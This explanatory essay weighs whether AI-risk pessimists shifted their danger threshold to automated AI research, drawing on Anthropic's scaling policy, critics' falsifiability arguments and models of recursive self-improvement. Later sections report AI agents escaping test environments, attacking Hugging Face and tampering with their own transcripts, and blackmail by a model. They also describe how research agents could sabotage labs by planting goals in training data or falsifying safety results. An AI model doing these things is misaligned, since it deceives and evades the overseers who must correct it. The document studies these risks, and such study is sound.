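# Does moving the AI danger threshold to the automation of AI research shift the goalposts?

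## What the dispute is about

Many people who fear losing control of AI now say the critical point comes when AI systems can do AI research themselves. Critics reply that the same camp named earlier danger points, and moved the threshold further out each time AI passed one without catastrophe. Some add that this makes the view impossible to test.

One written example is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The policy ties the company's precautions to what its models can do, and a changelog lists the revisions since the first version of September 2023. That version treated an early capacity for autonomous replication (a model copying itself to new computers and keeping itself running without human help) as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded this capacity to a "checkpoint", which prompts more testing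 and faster preparation, and added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development. The company explained that it had chosen the old trigger to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats. It no longer thought that replication at that level called for the stricter standard.

A critic can see this one revision as a complete example of shifting the goalposts. A defender can see it as a company correcting a provisional guess, and can add that the changelog contains no report of a model reaching the old threshold before the revision. Which reading is right depends on exactly what the company changed.

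### The terms

In this dispute, a pessimist is someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to escape human control with catastrophic results, or likely enough to warrant drastic precautions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are at the extreme end. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) summarizes their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as arguing that AI trained by anything like today's methods will acquire aims foreign to ours and, once it is stronger than we are, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Other pessimists put the odds much lower but still want drastic precautions.

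The critics make all or part of the goalpost charge. Barnett and colleagues work on AI and think that ordinary testing and repair can make it safe. Other critics don't share that confidence and object only to the pessimists' reasoning.

The writer Dan Williams describes a cluster of beliefs common among people who work on AI: that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, and that the world will change radically soon afterwards. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), Williams accepts the direction of these predictions but doubts their speed and scale. Holding these beliefs does not make someone a pessimist, since a person could hold all three and look forward to the result. Pessimists also expect loss of control, a state in which humans can no longer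 correct, stop or replace AI systems.

The pessimists' definition of losing control is demanding. AI models have already broken out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). That is alarming, but developers who can still switch off and retrain such a model have not lost control of it by this definition.

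A danger threshold is the AI capability at which a person says catastrophe becomes likely or possible. If AI reaches that capability and no catastrophe follows, someone who called catastrophe likely has much more to explain than someone who called it possible.

The danger threshold is the automation of AI research, meaning AI systems that do most or all of the work of the scientists and engineers who build AI. Writing code is only part of that work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, contrasts figures like this with an experiment from the summer of 2026. Its designers took research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They gave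 AI agents the questions without the papers, and human researchers graded the results. The agents could build the technical setup for an experiment, but they kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed. One experiment on one summer's models cannot show where the limit lies, but it does show why lines of code are a poor measure of how much research AI has taken over.

Anthropic considers the threshold reached if a model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons probably related to automation.

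Pessimists worry mainly that automation might start recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI faster. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a loop in 1965, and Yudkowsky later popularised the name. Pessimists argue that the loop leads to loss of control because the systems improve faster than people can test and correct them. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its 2024 threshold, writing that advances could outpace its ability to evaluate risks and respond to them. But AI research might also be automated without the loop accelerating. Anthropic cautions in its policy that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

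Moving the goalposts means changing a test after seeing the result. Suppose a pessimist says that AI able to write working software will bring disaster. When that AI arrives without a disaster, the pessimist says that the real danger was always AI that does research. By saying "always", the pessimist avoids admitting the mistake and stays as confident as before. The same change of threshold would be largely unobjectionable if the pessimist admitted being wrong about software, explained why, and became less confident in the rest of their view.

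### Four things that can move

People complain of moved goalposts when any of four things changes, but the charge properly applies to only one of them, the capability that a person calls dangerous. To prove the charge against a pessimist, a critic has to show a relocation, meaning that the pessimist moved the danger threshold from one capability to another.

A pessimist who used to expect automated AI research in 2040 and now expects it in 2028 has changed a forecast, not the danger threshold. Forecasts of AI err in both directions. Williams recalls a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with a proven record of prediction, gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. That bad miss counts against the forecasters' sense of timing, but the tournament did not cover whether an AI that wins gold medals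 is dangerous.

Another kind of threshold is the safeguard trigger, the capability at which a company's policy calls for stronger precautions. A careful company sets its trigger well short of the point where it expects disaster, so if a model reaches the trigger and no disaster follows, no prediction has failed. An example comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do and assesses the risk of losing control of them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of mid-July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

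Labs can also move triggers for convenience. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if a model technically crosses a lab's line in a way that seems harmless, the lab will probably modify the line. Labs can also change how they respond to a trigger. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research, partly because it believed that pausing alone made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Critics of the company may well object to that change, but their objection is to how Anthropic keeps its promises, and automated AI research remained among the capabilities that its policy singles out.

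Strictly speaking, Anthropic's October 2024 change was also a change of trigger. It bears on the charge of shifting the goalposts only because the company gave its reason, which was that replication at the levels it first had in mind did not need the stricter safeguards. The company had therefore changed its judgement about the danger.

Either side can change the evidence it demands of the other without changing anything else in its position. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a list of bad behaviour by existing models, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, as a sign that AI acquires alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail is thoroughly human behaviour, so the list is evidence against alien drives. They also cite the millions of people who use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting against them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers trained these systems to sound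 friendly, so friendly talk is weak evidence about the systems' drives. Each side has a reason to discount the other's best observations, and each can accuse the other of raising the standard of evidence.

Anthropic raised its own standard of evidence for judging models against its thresholds. Under its 2023 policy, it relied on tests specified in advance. From October 2024, it required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, reasoning that fixed tests might miss new risks or raise alarms too early. Such a change can alter the verdict on a model even if the model and the threshold stay the same.

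### Two claims in one charge

The accusation of shifting the goalposts combines a historical claim with a logical one. The historical claim is that pessimists named a capability as the danger threshold, AI reached it, no catastrophe followed, and they then named a later one. Documents can settle whether this happened, provided the critic tracks what particular people said over time. If one writer feared AI that copies itself and another feared AI that does research, neither has shifted the goalposts. A critic may fairly complain that a movement should answer publicly for all its members' warnings, but that is weak evidence that any one member reasons badly.

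The logical claim is that the pessimists' view is unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would count against it. Barnett and colleagues write that a theory of how AI training goes wrong is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) contains a version closer to the threshold question. Believers in the scaling hypothesis, the idea that larger models and more computing power will keep producing more intelligence, sometimes explain the absence of an explosive take-off by saying that AI has not yet reached a critical capability. *Humanity in the Age of AI* rejects that defence, arguing that the measured relation between a model's size and its performance undermines it. Salvaggio expects people to respond to the failed NeurIPS experiment with the same defence, since nobody had said that those particular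 models could improve themselves.

Either claim can be true without the other. A pessimist with a poor record, having moved the danger threshold three times, might now hold a testable view with a clear definition and a stated consequence. Somebody else might have named superintelligence as the danger thirty years ago and never changed position, while treating everything that happens short of superintelligence as irrelevant. The historical claim would be false of that person, but the logical claim may well be true. Much of Barnett and colleagues' criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares is a version of the logical claim. They complain that the pair have met each new piece of evidence by saying their theories were compatible with it all along.

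Even if both claims were true, the danger could still be real, because people sometimes argue badly for true conclusions. If the charge of goalpost-shifting succeeds, it removes a reason to believe the pessimists without giving any reason to think AI is safe.

### Why the question is pressing in December 2026

Until recently the dispute was about a future threshold. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as basing that decision "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In a document dated November 9, Anthropic said it believed, but was uncertain, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold.

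Outsiders can check only part of the basis for this. METR had studied the question with access to Anthropic's internal data, and found that the company's models were improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate, probably mostly because of AI's own contribution. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

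Anthropic has also begun to slow down. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Gangwar reports that the company postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, and Amodei said the wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

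If 2027 passes without serious harm, critics will have grounds to add automated AI research to their list of supposed danger points that AI passed safely. Pessimists will be able to reply that Anthropic declared only that a trigger for safeguards had been met, that it based this on a forecast, and that no model had yet taken over from the company's researchers.

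## The critics' case: a line that keeps moving cannot be tested

In June 2023, more than a year before Anthropic wrote automated AI research into its policy, the investor Marc Andreessen dismissed the fear that AI will kill everyone as unscientific. "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" he asked in an essay published by a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded. He also asked how we would know that we were getting into a danger zone, and said the pessimists' only answer was usually that you can't prove it won't happen.

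Andreessen complained that there was no line at all, not that anyone had moved one. A pessimist who names automated AI research as the line, and defines it as tightly as Anthropic does, has answered his question about the danger zone. Andreessen's own position is that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, so it cannot want anything, and that fearing it will decide to kill us is a category error. This is also hard to test, because it is difficult to think of anything an AI system could do that would count against it. He has money at stake too, since AI is central to many of the start-ups he invests in (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*).

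In 2024 Matthew Barnett made the complaint more precise in a reply to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. As Barnett understood it, several people there thought the chance of doom this century was above 80% unless the world paused AI development. His own figure was below 20%. He objected that MIRI's researchers rarely made novel predictions about the time before doom, meaning predictions that rival views would not also make. "AI will get better at mathematics" is not novel in this sense, because optimists expect it too. Barnett argued that people who understand AI well enough to be so confident about the outcome should be able to predict something surprising about the years before it. He did not accept the reply that endpoints can be easier to predict than the path to them.

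Soon after the US election of November 2024, Bloomberg reported that the top AI companies were getting disappointing results from scaling up their models. From the New World's *Progressive “Groups”, AI, and Diminishing Returns* accused "AI Doomers" of calling this obvious while moving the "goalposts", even though their push for legislation had assumed that scaling would never run into diminishing returns. It also described its author's arguments at conferences with believers in endless scaling, who answered evidence of a slowdown with hypotheticals such as "What if we get recursive self improvement?"

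That anecdote comes close to the charge at issue, since it describes people who retreat to self-improvement when pressed on another claim. But the author names none of them, so nobody can check what they had said before. The slowdown also proved a poor guide to AI progress as a whole. Williams cites METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time. That length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and the doubling time has shortened to three or four months since 2024. Larger models alone may still bring diminishing returns, but the field found other ways to improve AI.

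In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. By the spring of 2025, critics could point to two years without a disaster. The blogger daveshap, in *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, observed that the pause never happened, research sped up, and "nothing bad happened either". The lack of a disaster counts against anyone who said one would probably follow within two years. It counts much less against people who wanted a pause as a precaution, because a precaution can be reasonable even if the harm never occurs.

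On August 9, 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints the post with an endorsement from the economist Tyler Cowen. According to Sacks, the pessimists had predicted that the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its competitors behind and quickly become godlike. Instead, he wrote, the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and different models were becoming good at different things. He considered the overtaking especially strong evidence, because competitors should not be able to catch a model that is rapidly improving itself. He acknowledged that this could change.

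Sacks had good evidence that no take-off was under way in August 2025. It was much weaker evidence about what will happen once AI does the research itself, because no company had an AI that could do that.

Barnett returned to the subject in November 2025 with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. All three are at Mechanize, a company whose business is automating work, and they open their essay by noting that their critics expect what the company does to destroy the world. They have a commercial interest in the pessimists being wrong, but their argument is still the most careful of the group.

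Barnett and colleagues ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory of AI training that has consequences for systems we can examine today. They say it would be unreasonable to ask for a hostile superintelligence as proof. They complain that the pair foresaw neither language models nor how easy it would be to make AI with today's abilities behave in a friendly way. The pair say that their theory fits all this anyway. They may be reinterpreting their old claims, or the claims may always have been too vague to be proved wrong, and Barnett and colleagues don't think it matters which.

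Critics also attack the pessimists' reason for discounting the years that have passed without catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the history of AI into a time before it can overpower us, when engineers can test their ideas, and a time after, when those ideas must already work because there will be no second try. Every capability AI has reached so far belongs to the first period. So a pessimist who accepts this division can watch AI pass any number of supposed danger points and learn little about the point at which it could overpower us.

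Barnett and colleagues deny that the divide is sharp. Their example is Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but is in no position to take over the world. They expect AI to spend a long time in that middle range, able to resist control in some circumstances but not in others, while people observe the problems and fix them. If they are right, each threshold passed without disaster gives a little evidence about what comes later. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the divide is sharp, safety before it is poor evidence of safety after it. Much of the dispute over goalposts depends on this disagreement, which years without a disaster can't resolve by themselves.

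### Few critics aim the charge at automated AI research

In 2026, many people attacked the idea of recursive self-improvement, but few argued that pessimists had moved the danger threshold to that point.

The nearest case is Higgins (2026), who on December 2, in *Hyster-AI*, called recursive self-improvement "one of the latest pressure points" in yet another panic by people whose fear of AI has become irrational. "Latest" and "yet another" imply a series of panics, but not that the same people moved from one to the next. Higgins also concedes that the idea of self-improving AI is concerning on its face.

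Other critics have different complaints. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is supposed to be, and treats the intelligence explosion as one of the promises that keep the AI boom going. This suspicion of salesmanship would apply equally if no pessimist had ever changed position. Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, compares the pessimists to Paul Ehrlich, whose book *The Population Bomb* predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s, and to the computer modellers who later put that fear into charts and numbers. The comparison is a fair warning about extending exponential curves into the future. But Ehrlich gave a date for his prediction and was proved wrong, so the comparison fits poorly with the charge that the pessimists' view cannot be tested.

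Naam (2026), the most quantitative of these critics, treats self-improvement as measurable. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, he estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away, though he says he could be wrong and that better data are needed. Part of his case in September was that AI progress showed no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's finding of a speed-up at Anthropic came out in November. A loop can speed up progress without being strong enough to sustain itself, so his estimate could still be right. But new data could also show it to be wrong, and anyone who argues as Naam does therefore can't claim that the pessimists' threshold is untestable.

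The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan comes closer to arguing from a milestone that has already passed. In September 2026, he wrote that a year earlier many people had hoped or feared that software output would explode and programmers would become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have now roughly reached that point. They ship software somewhat faster but still need the programmers, and it is unclear whether users are better off. Narayanan expects the automation of research tasks to go the same way. He thinks AI can take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, but that humans will still have to do the work between those tasks, which will limit the pace of research.

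His precedent is mostly about economics. It shows that a milestone that sounded decisive turned out to be gradual, which is a good reason to doubt the next one. It would support the charge that pessimists moved the goalposts only if some of them had named AI-written code as the point of catastrophe.

### The argument in steps

Different critics supply different parts of the case. Put together, it runs like this, with each step marked as a claim about history or about logic:

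1. Pessimists named some earlier capability as the danger threshold. (Historical)
2. AI reached that capability and no catastrophe followed. (Historical)
3. The same pessimists then named a later capability, most recently the automation of AI research, and stayed as confident as before. (Historical)
4. They will do the same after any future uneventful passing. (Historical, by extrapolation)
5. If so, no uneventful passing can count against their view. (Logical)
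6. Their view makes no other prediction that anyone could check before the catastrophe. (Logical)
7. If nothing we could observe before the catastrophe would count against a view, the view gives us no good reason to expect the catastrophe. (Logical)

Conclusion: the pessimists' view gives us no good reason to expect a catastrophe when AI research is automated.

The conclusion follows from the steps. But establishing the first three requires names, dates and quotations, and the critics who complain of a series of moves mostly don't give them. Step 4 predicts how people will behave, and a few past moves are weak evidence for that. A pessimist could weaken the prediction today by writing down what they will conclude if AI research is automated and nothing terrible follows.

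Since 2024, Barnett has focused his criticism on step 6. Some pessimists have made predictions. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the "AI 2027" forecast, wrote a scenario of AI's development up to 2026, and Williams judges that it has held up surprisingly well. That is impressive, but it only partly answers Barnett, because testing step 6 requires a prediction on which the two sides differ. An optimist who understood the technology well could have written much of the same scenario and still expected a good outcome.

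Step 7 holds only for a view whose parts are all untested, so a critic has to show that the pessimists' view is one. A forecast that we can't test in advance may still rest on parts that we can. Nobody has tested a full nuclear war, for example, but we have excellent reason to think it would kill enormous numbers of people, because we know what one bomb does to one city. Barnett and colleagues accept that a forecast can be supported this way, which is why they ask for evidence about today's training methods.

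### A strong version and a modest one

The seven steps make up the strong version of the charge, which is that the pessimists' view is empty because it fits anything that might happen before the catastrophe it predicts. Andreessen suggests this with his questions about falsification, and Barnett and colleagues say it outright when they call the book's approach closer to theology than to science.

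The modest version of the argument is only that each time AI passed a supposed danger point without disaster, the pessimists should have become somewhat less confident, and that they did not. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, for example, Mohamed El Louadi argues that sixty years without recursive self-improvement or strategic misalignment (AI scheming towards its own aims) call for "a Bayesian update toward skepticism of near-term existential catastrophe". A Bayesian update is a change of confidence in proportion to the evidence.

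An example with invented numbers shows how large such a change should be. Suppose a pessimist considers two theories equally likely: that each of three AI capabilities had a 20% chance of bringing catastrophe, and that none of them had any chance. If AI reaches all three and nothing happens, the pessimist's confidence in the first theory should fall from 50% to about 34%. If the chance under that theory had been only 2% each time, confidence should fall only to about 48%. The critic therefore has to find out how dangerous the pessimist said each capability was.

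This is also the problem with El Louadi's sixty years. For nearly all of that time no machine could do any AI research, so both theories predicted that nothing would happen, and those years can't show which is right. He also points out that annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But scores can't exceed 100%, so gains must shrink as models approach the top. He wrote this in November 2025, a year before METR reported the acceleration at Anthropic.

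The two versions conflict. Passing a threshold uneventfully gives pessimists a reason to lose confidence only if their view made predictions, and a view compatible with everything makes none. Sacks thinks the prediction of a runaway take-off has failed, which means it was testable. Barnett and colleagues call the theory unfalsifiable, but in the same essay they treat the absence of murderous plots among today's AIs as evidence against it.

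Critics could reply that the theory is testable but its holders won't accept the result. This is a better charge than saying the theory is empty, because it concerns how people treat evidence and can be checked against what they have said. Under probability theory, if an observation would raise your confidence in a theory, then failing to make that observation when you could have must lower it at least a little. Yudkowsky and Soares count bad behaviour by current models as evidence for their theory, so they can't also say that good behaviour is irrelevant, though they can argue that it counts for much less.

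Such disputes are harder to settle because the two sides mostly agree about what AI has done so far. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning behind 209 conclusions about existential risk from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, then compared the optimists' reasoning with the pessimists' in more than 9,000 pairings. It found that the two sides disagree over forecasts and over what causes what, but rarely over current facts. For example, Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control superintelligence for good, agree about the present state of the technology but disagree about how fast it will advance and whether we could recover from a failure. Two such people can watch AI pass the same milestone, agree that no disaster followed, and both keep their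 earlier beliefs. The modest critic argues that at least one of them should have shifted a little.

### Why critics think it matters for policy

Critics fear that restrictions on AI would have no end point, unlike a ban on an untested drug, which a regulator lifts once trials show the drug is safe. Andreessen describes pessimists as arguing that governments must take precautions because people like him cannot rule out a catastrophe. For some pessimists, he says, those precautions extend to banning AI development or bombing data centres. If the only justification is that a catastrophe cannot be ruled out, and no evidence could ever rule it out, then the restrictions can stay forever, however many years pass without a disaster.

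Critics disagree about what harm such restrictions would do. Sacks worries about losing a race with other countries. Fortune (2026) reported from the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that he called the pessimists' mindset a "self-inflicted injury" for the United States. From the New World links the complaint to SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of large AI models that failed in 2024, and calls on the public to remember the pessimists' mistakes the next time they propose a law. El Louadi thinks fear of superintelligence distracts governments from lost jobs, biased systems and the concentration of computing power in a few firms. He and Andreessen have almost nothing else in common politically, but both warn that the largest companies can use the fear to write rules that suit themselves.

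The argument is strong against a restriction that nobody has said how to lift, but it has little force against one with a stated end condition, such as a pause that ends when developers can show that they can still correct and shut down their most capable systems. The argument also depends on the strong version of the charge. Proving only the modest version shows that the pessimists' estimate is too high, but a pessimist who lowers it from 50% to 34% still has an excellent reason to want precautions. Williams, who is sceptical of a fast take-off, says that no sceptical argument he knows of is conclusive, and that this should weigh heavily in what societies decide to do.

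Narayanan goes further in the pessimists' direction. He doubts that an explosion is near, but he would draw the legal line at about the place where the pessimists now put the danger. He expects no sudden jump when AI takes over research tasks, because people will still be needed between the tasks, and he thinks their presence keeps humans in control. But he says control could break under "full RSI", a closed loop in which AI builds its successors without those people. He would rather have governments regulate that loop than limit computing power or superintelligence.

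## The defenders' case: the threshold follows from a mechanism

Defenders of the pessimists answer the charge that they moved the danger threshold to automated AI research in two ways. The constancy defence is that the threshold never moved, because the danger was always AI that can design better AI, and none of the systems people have lived with safely could do that. The learning defence is that the threshold did move, for good reasons, because earlier thresholds were provisional and experience with real systems showed which capabilities matter.

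The constancy defence can draw on old texts. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed us at all intellectual activities could design a better machine still. Hanson and Yudkowsky were debating AI that improves itself in 2008, and Yudkowsky later devoted *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* to Good's thesis. The idea is therefore old, but a particular pessimist who warned about some other capability in 2023 may not have had it in mind at the time.

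The learning defence fits Anthropic's own explanation for downgrading autonomous replication. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* argues that each new model is so impressive that people can't see what it lacks until a better one arrives, so they learn as much about the question of machine intelligence as about the answer. For example, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said at the launch of GPT-5 that AI would count as generally intelligent once it could learn continuously, a gap the blogger had never heard him mention before. Altman was describing a goal rather than a danger, which suggests that people revise such thresholds for reasons other than defending a failed prediction.

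A pessimist cannot have always thought that AI research was the danger threshold and also have learned it from experience. Both answers can be true if they are about different claims. Someone might have believed since 2008 that AI becomes dangerous when it can do AI research, and have learned since then that fluent conversation comes many years earlier. Two pessimists can also each give one of the answers honestly. The critics' suspicion is justified when the same person says "always" to deny having moved the threshold, then says "we learned" once somebody produces an old quotation that contradicts this.

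Yudkowsky and Soares fit neither defence neatly, because automated AI research is not their danger threshold. In *What if AI is developed only slowly*, on their book's website, they write, "Our predictions are about endpoints, not pathways." They think the point of no return comes when AIs become able to take the planet's resources for themselves. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the same site, they name AI that builds smarter AI as one of perhaps a dozen factors that might set off sudden progress. They say they don't know which factor it will be, and that their conclusion would hold even if progress stayed slow.

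Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk*, objected that an intelligence explosion was a key part of the pair's story and that they had barely defended it. Max Harms replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the explosion is not "load bearing", and that the book's scenario deliberately uses AIs that can't improve themselves much. Harms grants that Yudkowsky's institute has talked about rapid self-improvement since its early days. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, recalls a scenario that Yudkowsky especially used to advocate, in which a small team's system improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. If the pair's emphasis has changed, it has shifted away from self-improvement, not toward it, as the goalpost charge alleges.

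### Why defenders single out AI research

Defenders treat the automation of AI research as more than the latest item on a list of worries because it can make every other capability arrive sooner, including the dangerous ones. Most capabilities do little to hasten the next one. An AI that designs drugs, for example, may do great good or great harm, but it doesn't speed up the development of later AI.

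*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop. As AI systems get better at research, they enlarge the research workforce. That workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, co-wrote the paper, as did staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, the computers available to one leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. They focus on software because a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years to design and manufacture.

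### When the loop fades and when it accelerates

Each improvement adds researchers to the loop, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next improvement takes more work. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is larger.

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Each time the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Suppose the first doubling in efficiency takes 12 months. If each doubling needs three times as much work as the one before, the doubled workforce will take 18 months to complete the second. If each doubling needs only one and a half times as much work, the second will take 9 months.

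| Doubling of efficiency | Months needed if each doubling takes 3 times the work of the last | Months needed if each doubling takes 1.5 times the work of the last |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 18 | 9 |
| Third | 27 | 6.8 |
| Fourth | 40.5 | 5.1 |
| Fifth | 60.8 | 3.8 |
| All five (a 32-fold gain) | about 13 years | about 3 years |

Progress slows down if the work grows by slightly more than a factor of two and speeds up if it grows by slightly less, even though the researchers are doing the same kind of thing in both cases. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron releases slightly less than one further neutron on average. A little extra uranium is enough to push the average above one, and then the reaction runs away.

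Researchers summarise the balance in a number called r, which is roughly how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research effort so far. The loop fades if r is below 1 and accelerates if r is above 1. In the table, r is about 0.6 for the slow case and 1.7 for the fast one. Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's estimates from the history of three AI subfields, which centre on values between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed the loop, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But the data are thin, and many things might slow the loop.

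One obstacle is that people still do part of the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) breaks the condition for a self-sustaining loop into three numbers whose product must exceed 1:

- how much progress in algorithms a given increase in research effort brings;
- how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve.

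The first number is 1.7 in the fast case, and this example sets the third at 1. If a 10% gain in AI's capabilities adds 10% to research effort, the second number is also 1, the product is 1.7 and the loop accelerates. If human work limits the increase in effort to 5%, the second number is 0.5, the product is 0.85 and the loop fades. This difference is why defenders can place the danger at the automation of AI research even though years of AI assistance have done no such harm. The calculation also fits Narayanan's point that people working between the automated tasks will limit the pace.

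Partial automation can still speed up AI progress considerably. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI would have to help to double the pace of AI progress, which is approximately the speed-up METR found at Anthropic. Progress comes from chips as well as ideas, so ideas would have to arrive two to three times as fast. Finding ideas takes experiments as well as labour, so on a simple model the labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because ideas also get harder to find, the help must keep growing just to hold the new pace, and Cotra's rough guess for today is tenfold. AI's contribution can therefore grow a great deal before progress looks much faster from outside. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

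Other obstacles would remain even if AI did all the work. The fast case in the table, taken literally, produces infinitely many doublings by the end of month 48. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth of this kind requires the time for each cycle of the loop to shrink towards zero, but training a leading model can take three months or more. Companies can improve a model without retraining it from scratch, though nobody knows how much progress this allows. Ord's point rules out little more than infinite growth, since progress could still grow faster than exponentially for a while.

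Experiments also need chips. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. It is unsettled whether experiments have to grow that much.

The table also treats a doubling of efficiency as a doubling of researchers, which is generous. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that models of this type imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. It therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research it does per unit of computing power. In 80% of its simulated cases, the returns to efficiency were lower than the returns to capability. AI might therefore learn to do nearly every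 research task and still not set off an intelligence explosion. Ord argues that the same simplification may instead understate what the loop can do, because a model of efficiency leaves out the possibility that AI researchers also become more intelligent.

### From faster research to loss of control

Fast progress is dangerous only if it leaves people too little time to make each system safe. Ord expects recursive self-improvement to speed up AI's capabilities more than safety research, deliberation inside companies or the public's understanding. It would also make the jumps between releases larger, so society might never get to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.

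Chan and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to patients one at a time. They think defenders might keep up in computer security, where attack and defence are both mostly digital. AI could also speed up safety research. The argument from speed therefore depends on how much safety work has to happen at a human pace.

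A separate argument is that AI agents doing research inside a laboratory could sabotage that research if they had aims of their own. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes how such agents could plant dangerous goals in the data they generate for training later models, falsify the results of safety experiments, or fail to report bad behaviour when a company uses them to evaluate other AIs. Ord notes that a single such system could corrupt all its successors. The people in charge would then be relying on test results from the systems they were trying to test.

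There are some signs that AI agents will interfere with evidence about themselves. Chan and colleagues recount that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Investigators discovered this while people could still read and understand the records. Chan and colleagues warn that as people withdraw from the research, they may lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find such problems.

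Clymer and colleagues set a separate threshold for each argument. The threshold for sabotage is reached when AI has automated most of a laboratory's research, which they define as the point where losing its AI agents would hurt productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. The threshold for speed is AI that can improve itself to catastrophic capabilities quickly, for instance within a year, with little computing power and little human help. They say that AI may never cross this second threshold. If Naam is right that the self-improvement loop is too weak to sustain itself, the argument from speed loses most of its force, but AI agents could still sabotage safety work in a laboratory that was progressing at its old pace.

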